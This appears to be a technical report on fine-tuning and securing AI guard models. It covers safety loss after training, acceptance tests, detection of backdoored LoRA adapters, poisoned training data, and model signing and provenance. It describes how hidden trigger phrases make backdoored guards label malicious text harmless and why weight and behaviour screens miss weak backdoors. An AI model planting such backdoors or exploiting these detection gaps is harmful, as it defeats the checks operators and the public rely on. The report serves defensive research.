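The change in Granite Guardian is too large to be chance, but 20 prompts are too few to estimate its refusal rate after training precisely. It refused none of them, but its true rate could be as high as about 17%, since a guard with that rate would still have about a 2.5% chance of refusing none of the 20. WildGuard's fall from seven refusals to one is weaker evidence of a real change, and Llama Guard's rise from one to three could easily be chance.

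A larger problem is that guards are meant to label texts, not refuse requests, so a search for ordinary refusal phrases would put a correct "Yes" or "unsafe" in the "neither" column. This may be why 90% of Llama Guard's replies and 65% of WildGuard's fell into that column before any training. Hossain and colleagues don't report a miss rate for the labels, so their experiment doesn't show how many harmful texts any of the three guards would have let through.

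Alpaca is also an unusual choice of training data for a guard. It teaches a model to answer requests at length, whereas an operator would normally train a guard on labelled examples from its own field. The training was closer to retraining the guard for a different task, although Hossain and colleagues present it as ordinary specialization for a field such as medicine or law. A guard that starts writing answers after this training has learned the task in the data.

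The researchers also ran a larger test on WildGuard, using prompts from four public collections and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The share of prompts that drew a harmful reply rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after training and fell to 3.6% with the remedy. But this test scored replies that WildGuard wrote when used as a chatbot, which no operator would show to a customer. A guard can write a harmful reply to a prompt and still classify that prompt correctly.

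A decisive experiment would test each guard in its own template on labelled texts before and after training, and compare its miss rate, false alarm rate and share of unreadable verdicts. It would train the guards on labelled moderation examples from a specialist field, with Alpaca as a comparison, and repeat each run with several random seeds. It would also measure how much each guard improved in that field, because measuring only the damage would favour not training the guard at all.

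### Lessons from general models

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in general chat models, where refusals are a sensible thing to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Alpaca and on a similar collection called Dolly. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. Both models fulfilled more harmful requests after training on either collection, but the size of the increase varied between runs. After four passes through Dolly, one version of a Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%, although only the seed differed. A single run per guard, as in Hossain and colleagues' tables, can't show how much of a result is due to chance.

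Fraser and colleagues also replaced the human-written or borrowed answers in both collections with answers from the Llama model itself. Training on these did far less damage, so how unfamiliar the content is to the model seems to matter more than training itself. A guard that normally writes one word has probably never produced anything like Alpaca's answers. By this reasoning, Alpaca is a harsh test, and labelled moderation data should do less harm.

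Fine-tuning can also do more damage when the new data resemble the original safety data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) built their own safety-trained versions of Llama 2 so that they could control the safety data. They trained one version on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to Alpaca and another on the 5,000 least similar, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. Harmful answers rose from about 7% to 44.7% in the first version and to 39.7% in the second. The largest gap in any of their comparisons was 10.3 percentage points. They suggest that similar data activate the same parts of the model, so the new training overwrites the weights that hold the safety training.

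It isn't clear how this applies to guards. An operator's moderation examples closely resemble the guard's original training data, which would suggest more overwriting. But in Hsiung and colleagues' experiment, the new data taught the model to comply where the old data had taught it to refuse. Correctly labelled moderation examples repeat what the guard has already learned, so similarity could help to preserve it. Wrongly labelled examples would contradict that training and be especially damaging.

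The amount of safety data had a larger effect than its similarity. The version with all 7,774 safety examples gave harmful answers 32.3% of the time after training on Alpaca, less often than either version with 5,000. Mixing safety examples into the new data also helped. When safety examples made up 3% of the Alpaca training data, the version with the least similar safety data gave harmful answers 17.3% of the time. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, chose their safety examples more carefully and reduced harmfulness by up to 41% with only 0.05% more training data. An operator could similarly mix general moderation examples into its specialist data, which is simpler than penalizing movement along 32 directions.

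Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that a loss of ability can be mistaken for a loss of safety. They trained four general models on five tasks, two of which required only a letter or a yes-or-no answer. Some of the models then also answered safety questions with a single character. Llama Guard, the judge, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. After one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice questions, its measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, but much of that increase probably came from single-letter replies wrongly labelled unsafe.

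Hossain and colleagues may have seen the same effect in reverse, where models that normally give short labels learned to write long answers. Because they too used Llama Guard as the judge in the larger WildGuard test, some of the apparent rise in harmful replies may come from incoherent text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety and putting safety questions in the format the model was trained to use, which for a guard means testing it on labels.

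### Guards trained on moderation data

Several teams have trained guards on data closer to what an operator would use. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 1,000 publicly available safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. The team trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on these and added a small classifier that always returns "safe" or "unsafe". The guard's F1 fell by an average of only 0.35 points out of 100 on standard tests and rose by 45 points on three tests in unfamiliar formats. The training method was designed to keep verdicts consistent across formats, so ordinary fine-tuning might do worse. The training cases also came from four datasets that supply some of the standard tests, which makes it easier for the guard to keep its performance on the standard set.

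Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, trained several guards on a collection with 15 categories of harm. Llama Guard 3's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 88.2% on new items from the same sources, but the trained guards did much worse on two sources that had been kept out of training.

| Guard after training | F1, same sources | F1, new sources | Category F1, same sources | Category F1, new sources |
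|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Part of the drop may come from a different mix of harmful and harmless items, which affects F1. Mo and colleagues don't report how the untrained guards scored on the new sources, so their figures don't show how much of the drop training caused. But Wang and Li report that the unmodified Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.69 or 0.83, depending on its mode, on ToxicChat, one of the two sources. Although the scores aren't strictly comparable, because Mo and colleagues relabelled the items, they suggest that training made this guard worse on unfamiliar text.

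Operators may also train a guard several times as new needs arise. Mo and colleagues simulated this by training Qwen3Guard models on five areas of harm, one after another. The models got worse at naming the right category as training went on. Separate small guards for each area declined less, because adding a new one left the others unchanged.

Fine-tuning can also cause false alarms. *Membrane* (2026) describes a guard that stores past cases in a memory instead of retraining. Its developers also trained adapters on the same small set of interactions, and that guard refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6% to 5.4% for the guard with the memory.

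Small updates may do little harm. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), researchers repeatedly updated guards with examples of a new attack and retested them on 954 ordinary prompts. Their own small guard's F1 stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value. Llama Guard 3 8B finished with an F1 between 0.77 and 0.81, depending on the attack. But each series of updates used only about 50 prompts, far fewer than an operator might use to specialise a guard.

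Together, these studies suggest that a guard is unlikely to collapse completely when an operator trains it on well-labelled moderation data. It is more likely to perform worse on data from unfamiliar sources and on categories left out of its training, and an operator that tests only on data like its own won't see these losses.

### Unreadable verdicts

A damaged guard may return output that is neither "safe" nor "unsafe". The system fails open if the surrounding software then lets the text through, and fails closed if it blocks the text.

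Suppose that the software can't read a share q of the verdicts, and that the readable ones have a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f. The system's overall rates are then

| Handling of unreadable verdicts | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | q + (1 − q)m | (1 − q)f |
| Fail closed | (1 − q)m | q + (1 − q)f |

If a service receives 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless messages a day, with m at 10%, f at 1% and q at 2%, failing open lets 118 harmful messages through and wrongly blocks 980 harmless ones. Failing closed lets 98 harmful messages through and wrongly blocks 2,980 harmless ones. Many operators will prefer to fail open, because failing closed wrongly blocks 2,000 more messages a day to stop 20 more harmful ones.

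Whether a system fails open or closed matters most when the guard breaks down completely. If every verdict is unreadable, a system that fails closed blocks all traffic, and the operator will hear about it within minutes. A system that fails open works as if it had no guard, and its customers may not complain. Hossain and colleagues warn that unreadable outputs may pass silently through later checks. If Granite Guardian's replies after training were as incoherent as they describe, a system that failed open would have shown no outward sign of trouble.

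Some designs fail open even though nobody explicitly decided they should. In Mo and colleagues' own system, a first model selects the specialist guards that examine a text. If it selects none, the system labels the text safe. This saves time on harmless messages, but a damaged first model could let everything through by returning an empty list.

Reading the guard's scores instead of its words doesn't solve the problem, because the formula for p in the first section compares only the scores for "safe" and "unsafe". It gives a number even when some other word is much more probable. Software can detect this by also checking the combined probability of the two labels. If the total is low, the verdict is effectively unreadable.

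When the fine-tuned guard's verdict is unreadable, the software can send the text to the original guard or hold it for human review, rather than blocking or allowing every such case. The operator should keep the original guard available. The software should also count unreadable verdicts separately and raise an alarm when their share increases.

### An acceptance test for a customized guard

Before deploying a customized guard, an operator can run the same labelled items through the old guard and the new one and compare the verdicts. Both should run as they would in production, with the same template, threshold and code for reading verdicts. If the policy is changing too, the operator should first test the new weights under the old policy, because a new policy changes some of the correct answers.

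The items should cover the operator's own field and every category of harm in the policy, including categories unrelated to the customization. They should also include harmless texts that sound dangerous, such as the question about killing a Python process. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), which compares 19 guards in eight domains, different guards were strong in different domains, and newer versions in the same series were not always better on common risks. An overall average can hide such differences, which is a reason to report each category separately.

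Some test items should come from sources not used in training. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, found that the version that scored best on familiar data was the worst on unfamiliar data.

Because both guards judge the same items, the operator can count the verdicts that changed. Suppose a category has 200 violating items, and the old guard catches 180 of them and the new one 170. If the new guard misses 14 items that the old one caught and catches 4 that the old one missed, there is about a 3% chance that two equally good guards would differ by this much. If it instead misses 30 and catches 20, the net loss is still 10 items, but the chance is about 20%. The operator can't distinguish these cases from the two totals alone. The newly missed items are also worth reading, since they may all concern one subject.

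Each category needs enough items to reveal a loss. If the new guard misses none of the n items that the old one caught, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate of new misses still extends up to 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

| Items with no new misses | Highest compatible rate of new misses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% |

The percentages Hossain and colleagues report suggest that each category had only 10 or 16 prompts, so a single reply could move a category's result by 6 to 10 points. They attribute a rise from 0% to 10% in the physical harm category to a gap in the prompts on which they based their remedy, but the rise may be due to chance in a single reply.

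Three hundred items in each of 15 categories would be 4,500 violating items, plus harmless ones. Public data won't always have 300 items for every category. Mo and colleagues' collection has 32,460 items, but only 70 whose sole violation is child abuse and 132 whose sole violation concerns a mental health crisis. An operator may have to write and label more items for the rarest and most serious harms.

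The operator should decide in advance how large an increase in misses, false alarms and unreadable verdicts it will accept. With 15 categories and a 5% chance of a false warning in each, the chance of at least one false warning is about 54%. The operator should therefore run a larger test of any category that triggers a warning before rejecting the guard. It also has to repeat the whole test after every retraining, even with the same data and settings, because Fraser and colleagues found that changing the random seed alone can change the result.

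A guard that passes the test has kept its performance on similar items. It could still contain a deliberate backdoor, because ordinary test items are unlikely to include the signal that activates it.

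## Experiments on detecting hidden behaviour in adapters

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn a general model with 1.5 billion parameters into a guard against prompt injection, text written to make an AI system ignore its instructions. On 116 ordinary test items, a clean adapter gave 111 correct verdicts, and two adapters with a strong backdoor gave 111 and 110. Adding the hidden signal to the 60 malicious items made both backdoored adapters label all of them harmless.

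An operator that downloads an adapter doesn't know the signal, so it can't run that last test. It can instead run the adapter on many varied inputs and look for abnormal verdicts, or examine the numbers in the file without running anything. Only Lelle's experiments used guards. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) studied adapters for general tasks such as answering questions, and *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studied a small model that writes code.

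### Testing an adapter's behaviour

Lelle's behavioural test puts a short phrase in front of each malicious text and counts how often the guard then labels the text harmless. It repeats this with 21 different phrases. With 60 malicious texts, that makes 1,260 verdicts for each adapter. Let r_i be the share of malicious texts that the guard labels harmless when phrase i comes first. The test calculates two numbers:

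mean = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_21) / 21

gap = (largest r_i) − mean

A high mean suggests a backdoor that many phrases can activate, while a high gap suggests that one phrase works much better than the rest. Clean adapters score close to zero on both. The clean adapter in the example above missed 5 of the 60 malicious texts in their original form but almost none when a phrase came first, so even a few misses after an added phrase stand out.

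Lelle applied the test to 34 adapters, 4 clean and 30 with backdoors of varying strength. The threshold for each number was the highest value among the four clean adapters. When some of the phrases resembled the hidden signal, each number identified all 30 backdoored adapters, even if the signal itself was not on the list. Without any similar phrases, the gap identified 25 (83%) and the mean identified 26 (87%). There were no false alarms in either case. Lelle's list of missed adapters implies that only three exceeded neither threshold, so an operator that flagged any adapter exceeding at least one would have caught 27.

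All the missed adapters had weak backdoors. Backdoors of that strength worked in roughly 31% to 56% of attempts on average. That makes them less dangerous, but an attacker who can retry several times may not need a reliable backdoor.

The test did worse on a second hidden signal. When no phrase resembled it, the gap could not distinguish the three backdoored adapters from a clean one, and the mean caught only two of the three. An operator therefore has to guess roughly what the signal looks like. Even a good guess may not work on another guard, because two base models trained on the same data responded to different parts of the same signal. With suitable phrases, however, the thresholds from the 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave the right result for all seven adapters tested on a 7-billion-parameter model and all four on a small Llama model.

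A search could replace the fixed list of phrases. Lelle tried a program that starts with random phrases, alters them, and keeps the changes that push the guard's score furthest towards "harmless". It perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. Because it uses scores instead of verdicts, it can also detect a phrase that shifts the guard's score without changing its verdict.

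An established detection method called STRIP gave reversed results on the same six adapters. STRIP mixes an input with other material and measures how certain the model remains. In image recognition, a backdoor tends to keep the model's verdict fixed, so unusual certainty is the warning sign. Here the clean guards were more certain, and the published rule would have ranked each of them as more suspicious than any backdoored guard. An operator should therefore test a detection method on known examples of its own kind of guard before relying on it.

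Bulut compared models' outputs, which doesn't require guessing the signal. The backdoor made the model write code that sent its web requests to the wrong address. A script ran the original model and the adapted one on six ordinary tasks, with the correct answers supplied, and listed the words that the adapter had made at least twice as likely. An AI reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then read this one-page list and a short description of what the adapter was supposed to do. It flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of 48 clean ones. A second script, which applied a threshold to the first entry on the list, flagged 25 backdoored adapters and no clean ones.

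None of the six tasks contained the hidden signal, so the comparison probably worked because the backdoor made the wrong address slightly more likely even without it. This effect could be harder to notice in a guard. An unfamiliar web address stands out in a list of words, but a backdoored guard's wrong answer is "safe", which training without a backdoor also makes more likely for many texts. Researchers could test this by comparing the score gap u − s on the same harmful texts with and without the adapter, for both clean and backdoored guards.

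### How little four clean adapters can show

The absence of false alarms in Lelle's main test rests on four clean adapters. If the true false alarm rate is f, the chance that four clean adapters all pass is (1 − f)^4. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

The test therefore can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 53%, based on a one-sided 95% confidence bound. The two-sided interval used for the acceptance test in the previous section would extend to 60%.

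Setting the threshold at the highest value among the four clean adapters also guarantees that none of them exceeds it. A fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have about a one-in-five chance of exceeding it, because each of the five is equally likely to have the highest value.

Lelle's experiment with the second signal seems to contain such a case, a clean adapter with a gap of 0.031, which is above the earlier threshold of 0.025. The comparison is loose because the list of phrases was longer, but it shows how narrow the margin is. A single phrase that gets two of 60 malicious texts past the guard produces a gap of about 0.03, and a guard with a clean adapter could easily make two mistakes.

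Lelle acknowledges that the clean set is small and expects the thresholds to rise as more clean adapters are added. Higher thresholds would miss more weak backdoors. At a threshold of 0.10, the gap detected only about 80% of the backdoored adapters, even with phrases that resembled the signal.

### Reading the weights

An operator can test an adapter's weights before loading it, without having to guess the signal. Lelle's best statistic takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor. The adapters changed 196 matrices in the model, adding a matrix BA to each. The statistic is the standard deviation, across these 196 additions, of the typical size of an entry in BA (the square root of the average squared entry). It is larger when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

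On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the statistic ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 for the four clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for the 30 backdoored ones, in units of one ten-thousandth. The AUC (area under the curve) was therefore 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The statistic also detected every adapter that either behavioural measure had missed.

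This separation was fragile because the highest clean value and the lowest backdoored value differ by only about 1%, a gap roughly a third as large as the spread among the four clean adapters. Lelle describes this gap as an order of magnitude larger than that spread, which is inconsistent with the published ranges.

The statistic may also respond to something other than a working backdoor. Lelle trained a few adapters on too little poisoned data for the backdoor to work, and their values were also higher than those of every clean adapter. Perhaps unusual training examples raise the statistic, in which case an honest operator's own data might raise it too. The four clean adapters don't test this possibility, because they were all trained on the same data with the same settings and differed only in the random seed.

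Changing the adapters' rank moved the statistic much more than a backdoor did. When Lelle halved the rank, the original threshold missed all three backdoored adapters, and when Lelle doubled it, the threshold flagged all three clean ones. At each rank, a new threshold could still separate the two groups.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC fell to 0.65, measured on 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters. The random seed now affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The best of Lelle's other statistics reached an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the clean ones. On the small Llama model, the original statistic failed again, with an AUC of 0.56, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. Lelle compared ten statistics on this model, and with so few adapters, any one of them had a 10%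 chance of separating the two groups perfectly by luck, in either direction.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined many statistics instead of choosing one. The matrix that an adapter adds can be broken down into independent patterns of change, at most 16 of them for an adapter of rank 16. Each pattern has a strength, called a singular value and written σ. The researchers expected a backdoor, which links a signal to a fixed response, to put an unusual share of the total strength into a few patterns. They measured this with the share of the strongest pattern, E, and the entropy, H, which is low when the strength is unevenly distributed:

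E = σ_1 / (σ_1 + … + σ_16)

H = −Σ π_j ln π_j, where π_j = σ_j / (σ_1 + … + σ_16)

If all 16 patterns are equally strong, E is 6.25% and H is 2.77. If the strongest has half the total strength and the others share the rest equally, E is 50% and H falls to about 2.05. The other three statistics were the strength of the strongest pattern, the overall size of the change, and kurtosis, which measures how often a matrix has extreme entries. The researchers calculated all five for four attention matrices in one late layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. (Attention is the part of a layer that combines information from different words.)

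A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then turned the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers built a separate detector for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per family. Each detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters in its test, 50 clean and 50 backdoored.

The absence of false alarms is stronger evidence here than in Lelle's study because the researchers fixed the thresholds before the test. With 50 clean adapters in a family, the one-sided upper bound on the false alarm rate is 5.8%. But the new adapters came from the same kinds of task as the training set and used the same two kinds of hidden signal. The researchers also assumed that the attacker does not try to evade the detector.

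Bulut had the AI reviewer read a different one-page summary, computed from the weights without running the model on any text. The summary listed the words whose scores the adapter's weight changes seemed to affect most. The reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored or 48 clean adapters.

### Why the weight results differ

The three studies used different adapters and looked for different traces in them.

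| | Lelle | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Bulut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter's task | Guard against prompt injection | General tasks | Writing code |
| Size of base model | 1 to 7 billion parameters | 2 to 3 billion | 270 million |
| Matrices examined | Attention and feed-forward, all layers | Attention, one late layer | Mainly attention, all layers |
| Evidence used | One statistic at a time | 20 statistics together | Words linked to the weight changes |
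| Decision | Threshold set on the tested adapters | Detector trained on labelled examples | AI reviewer with no backdoored examples |

Bulut's result is the easiest to explain. The adapters changed only attention matrices, but the most informative part of the one-page summary came from the last layer's feed-forward matrices, which process each word separately after the attention step. That part of the page was therefore empty. When Bulut instead retrained all the weights in the model's layers, the same reviewer, working from the weights, flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Bulut warns that the failure applies to this summary and these kinds of adapter, and doesn't show that adapters are unreadable in general. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention matrices and still found clear traces.

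Training the detector probably made a large difference. The individual statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used had average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.98, and the best one differed between model families. Their detector could learn from labelled examples which combination of statistics to use. To get the same advantage, an operator would have to train hundreds of adapters on its own base model, including backdoored ones, and its detector might still miss kinds of backdoor missing from the examples.

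The findings on concentration are harder to reconcile. In Lelle's guards, statistics measuring how much a few patterns dominate the change had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, so a backdoor did not seem to concentrate the change much. This may be because even a clean guard adapter has the narrow task of choosing between two words, and a backdoor that chooses between the same two words need not make the change any narrower.

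Which layers an adapter changes may also affect detection. The adapters in the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues seem to have changed only the layer that the detector examined, so that layer would contain the whole backdoor. Lelle's adapters changed all 28 layers, and averaging the statistics over them could have diluted a strong trace in one layer. Running the trained detector on guard adapters that cover many layers would help separate these explanations. The clean adapters in such a test should include honest customizations with different data, ranks and training lengths.

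### Screening thousands of adapters

When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. If a public hub screened 10,000 adapters, 10 of them with a backdoor, and the rates from Bulut's comparison of outputs held, it would catch 10 × 41/48, or about 9, of the backdoored adapters. It would also flag 9,990 × 1/48, or about 208, of the clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged adapters would have a backdoor.

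If b is the share of adapters with a backdoor, t the share of those that the test catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The same test is much more useful when backdoors are common.

| Backdoored adapters among 10,000 | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 208 | 4% |
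| 100 | 85 | 206 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 854 | 188 | 82% |

The same calculation applies when an operator checks a single adapter. If the chance of a backdoor is 1 in 1,000 before the check, an alarm raises it to about 4%, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 6,700. Since an adapter that triggers an alarm still probably has no backdoor, the operator has good reason to investigate it but little reason to accuse its author.

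The estimate of 208 false alarms is very uncertain because it depends on one false alarm among 48 clean adapters. The two-sided 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%, so the number of false alarms could be from about 5 to 1,100. If 10 in 10,000 adapters are backdoored, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.086% for at least half the alarms to be real. To establish this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test about 3,500 clean adapters without any false alarms. Bulut tested 48, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 in each family.

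A hub could run a second test on the flagged adapters. If the second test had the same rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, about 7 backdoored adapters and 4 clean ones would remain flagged. But the errors may well be related, because an unusual but clean adapter could look odd in both its weights and its outputs. Lelle found a correlation of 0.74 between the best weight statistic and one of the behavioural measures, although part of that would come from the strength of the backdoors.

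The security company CrowdStrike announced its two-stage scanner in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026). According to Bulut, the scanner first puts into words the directions in which an adapter changes the model, then searches the suspicious models for a signal. The first stage could have trouble with guards for the same reason as the comparison of outputs, since training a guard normally produces the word "safe". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research intended as the basis for a scanner of whole open-weight models.

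AI reviewers can also run the model while they examine it. Bulut reports that Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 this ability, along with access to the weights. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 versions in which the researchers had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 2. However, GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so its result is weak evidence of how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

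### Approved exceptions that look like backdoors

A narrow change in a guard's verdicts may be what the operator intended. For example, a hospital might train its guard to allow questions about drug doses when the request carries a staff label. In a behavioural test, that label would look like a hidden signal that turns "unsafe" into "safe". To distinguish an approved, documented exception like this from hidden behaviour, a reviewer needs to know what the adapter is supposed to do.

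Bulut tested the reviewer with different written descriptions of the intended change. When the description said that the model must not send requests to new addresses, the reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 fully retrained models with a backdoor. When the description allowed the backdoor's redirection, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47. When it allowed a redirection to a different place, the reviewer flagged 42. The evidence was the same each time, so the reviewer was evidently comparing it with the description.

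This protects an operator against a supplier, but it protects the public less against the operator, which writes the description and can approve its own exceptions. Like a change to the written policy, the description should therefore go to someone who can judge whether the exception is acceptable.

The reviewer's success also depended on the kind of change. Among the fully retrained models, it found none of the 12 backdoors that altered a single character of an address. It flagged only 2 of 16 models with harmful changes that another AI model had proposed. Bulut designed the summary of the weights around the main backdoor and did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it. The rate of 41 in 48 for adapters comes from only one kind of backdoor.

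### Backdoored adapters in real use

There seems to be no public report of a backdoored guard adapter found in real use. Known attacks through model files have mostly worked differently. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the hosting service Hugging Face, which found five malicious models that had been downloaded 2,428 times. The main campaign used the model file to hide a program for controlling Windows computers, and later altered the chat template, the text that a model's software adds around each prompt.

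*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes files on the same service that were named as LoRA weights but ran malicious code when loaded. At the time of the report, the service had marked the repository as unsafe but left it publicly accessible. Both cases involve harmful code or templates. A backdoor in the weights contains no code for a malware scanner to find, so the lack of known backdoors of this kind is only weak evidence that none exist.

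Some backdoored guards are openly available for research. Hugging Face's page for Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) lists 32 models that cite the paper, including at least one of the deliberately backdoored adapters. Other researchers can test their detectors on such samples, and a clear label should keep most people from installing one by mistake. A signature cannot replace testing, because it identifies who vouched for a file but does not reveal any backdoor in it.

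An operator that trains its own adapter avoids the risk of a malicious download, but it still has to trust its training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that attackers can poison the data an operator gathers to retrain a guard. This matters most for operators that regularly update their guards with examples from live traffic, since outsiders can write some of those examples. The operator can record where each example came from and hold back a set of trusted items that includes nothing from live traffic.

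Testing adapters separately can also miss harmful behaviour. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that adapters which look harmless alone can be harmful together. An operator that combines several adapters in one guard should therefore run its behavioural tests on the finished combination, and repeat them whenever it adds, removes or replaces an adapter.

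## What signing and provenance records can prove about a guard

An operator that has tested a guard needs to know that the files it later loads are the ones it tested. A cryptographic signature can establish this because it shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. A provenance record shows where the guard came from. Both help against tampering, but an operator that deliberately weakens its own guard can still give it a valid signature.

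### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, develops the most widely backed open tool for signing models. The tool builds on Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version in April 2025. The file format became a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), that June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

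1. Hash every file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. If anyone changes a single weight, the number changes, and no one has published a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.
2. List the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.
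4. Link the key to a person or organisation, usually through a certificate.
5. Optionally, enter the signature in a public log.
6. Before loading the model, check the signature, hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest.

In symbols, if H is the hash function and the model has n files,

h_i = H(file_i)

M = (name_1, h_1), …, (name_n, h_n)

σ = Sign(private key, M)

The check succeeds only if σ matches M under the public key, H(file_i) equals h_i for every file, and the folder contains no extra files. One signature covers the whole list because, if each file had its own, someone could combine this month's adapter with last year's settings file and every signature would still be valid.

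*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sigstore handles steps 4 and 5. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a newly made key to that login and typically expires after 10 minutes. The signer doesn't need the key after signing, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Organisations can also use keys and certificates that they manage themselves.

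The public log is append-only, so nobody can quietly remove or rewrite an entry. It stores entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that one is present in a log of n entries takes only about log₂ n hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. A signer can search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that this detects misuse but doesn't prevent it. A thief who takes over an engineer's account can sign a bad guard, and the company will find out only if someone is checking the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

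Meiklejohn and colleagues also measured how long signing and checking a model take. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing the 30 gigabytes of files for Llama 3.1 8B, a common size for a guard, took 1.5 seconds. The 405-billion-parameter version took 32 minutes. Checking a model takes the recipient about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. The smaller models fitted in the server's memory, and a computer that reads them from a slow disk will take longer, but the time required is no reason to skip the check on a guard.

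The checking software can itself be faulty. Sigstore's *Releases* lists a fault in version 1.0 of the command-line tool: the tool could find a bad signature and still report that the check had passed. Version 1.0.1 fixed it. An operator should test its set-up by altering a file and confirming that the guard does not start.

### What a signer can claim

In September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose members include Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA, set out a broader case for signing in *Signing ML Artifacts*. The paper treats each signature as a claim made by a named party. The table applies the paper's three types of claim to guards.

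| Type of claim | Example for a guard |
|---|---|
| Integrity | This adapter has this hash |
| Provenance | We made this adapter by training this base model on this dataset |
| Property | This guard missed 12 of 300 fraud items in this test |

In each case, the recipient first decides whether it trusts the signer and then checks the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, the recipient can stop trusting that signer. This suits companies that deal with each other repeatedly. It protects the public less, since they don't choose the guard, rarely see any claims about it and can't withdraw their trust in a way the operator would notice.

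CoSAI also argues that signing removes the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only when recipients check the signatures. CoSAI goes too far in saying that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", and it cites no law or case for this. A signature could also help to show that a company approved a guard it knew to be weak.

Meiklejohn and colleagues make the narrower claim that a signed and logged model lets users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else and that the publisher meant to release it. They write that signing alone gives users no information about what a model does or how it was made.

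### Who signs and who checks

Among the model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC Catalog has gone furthest in signing models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, and users see a "Signed" badge on the model's page. IBM began signing its models on Hugging Face with the Granite 4.0 series. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has experimented with signing models automatically when their authors upload them.

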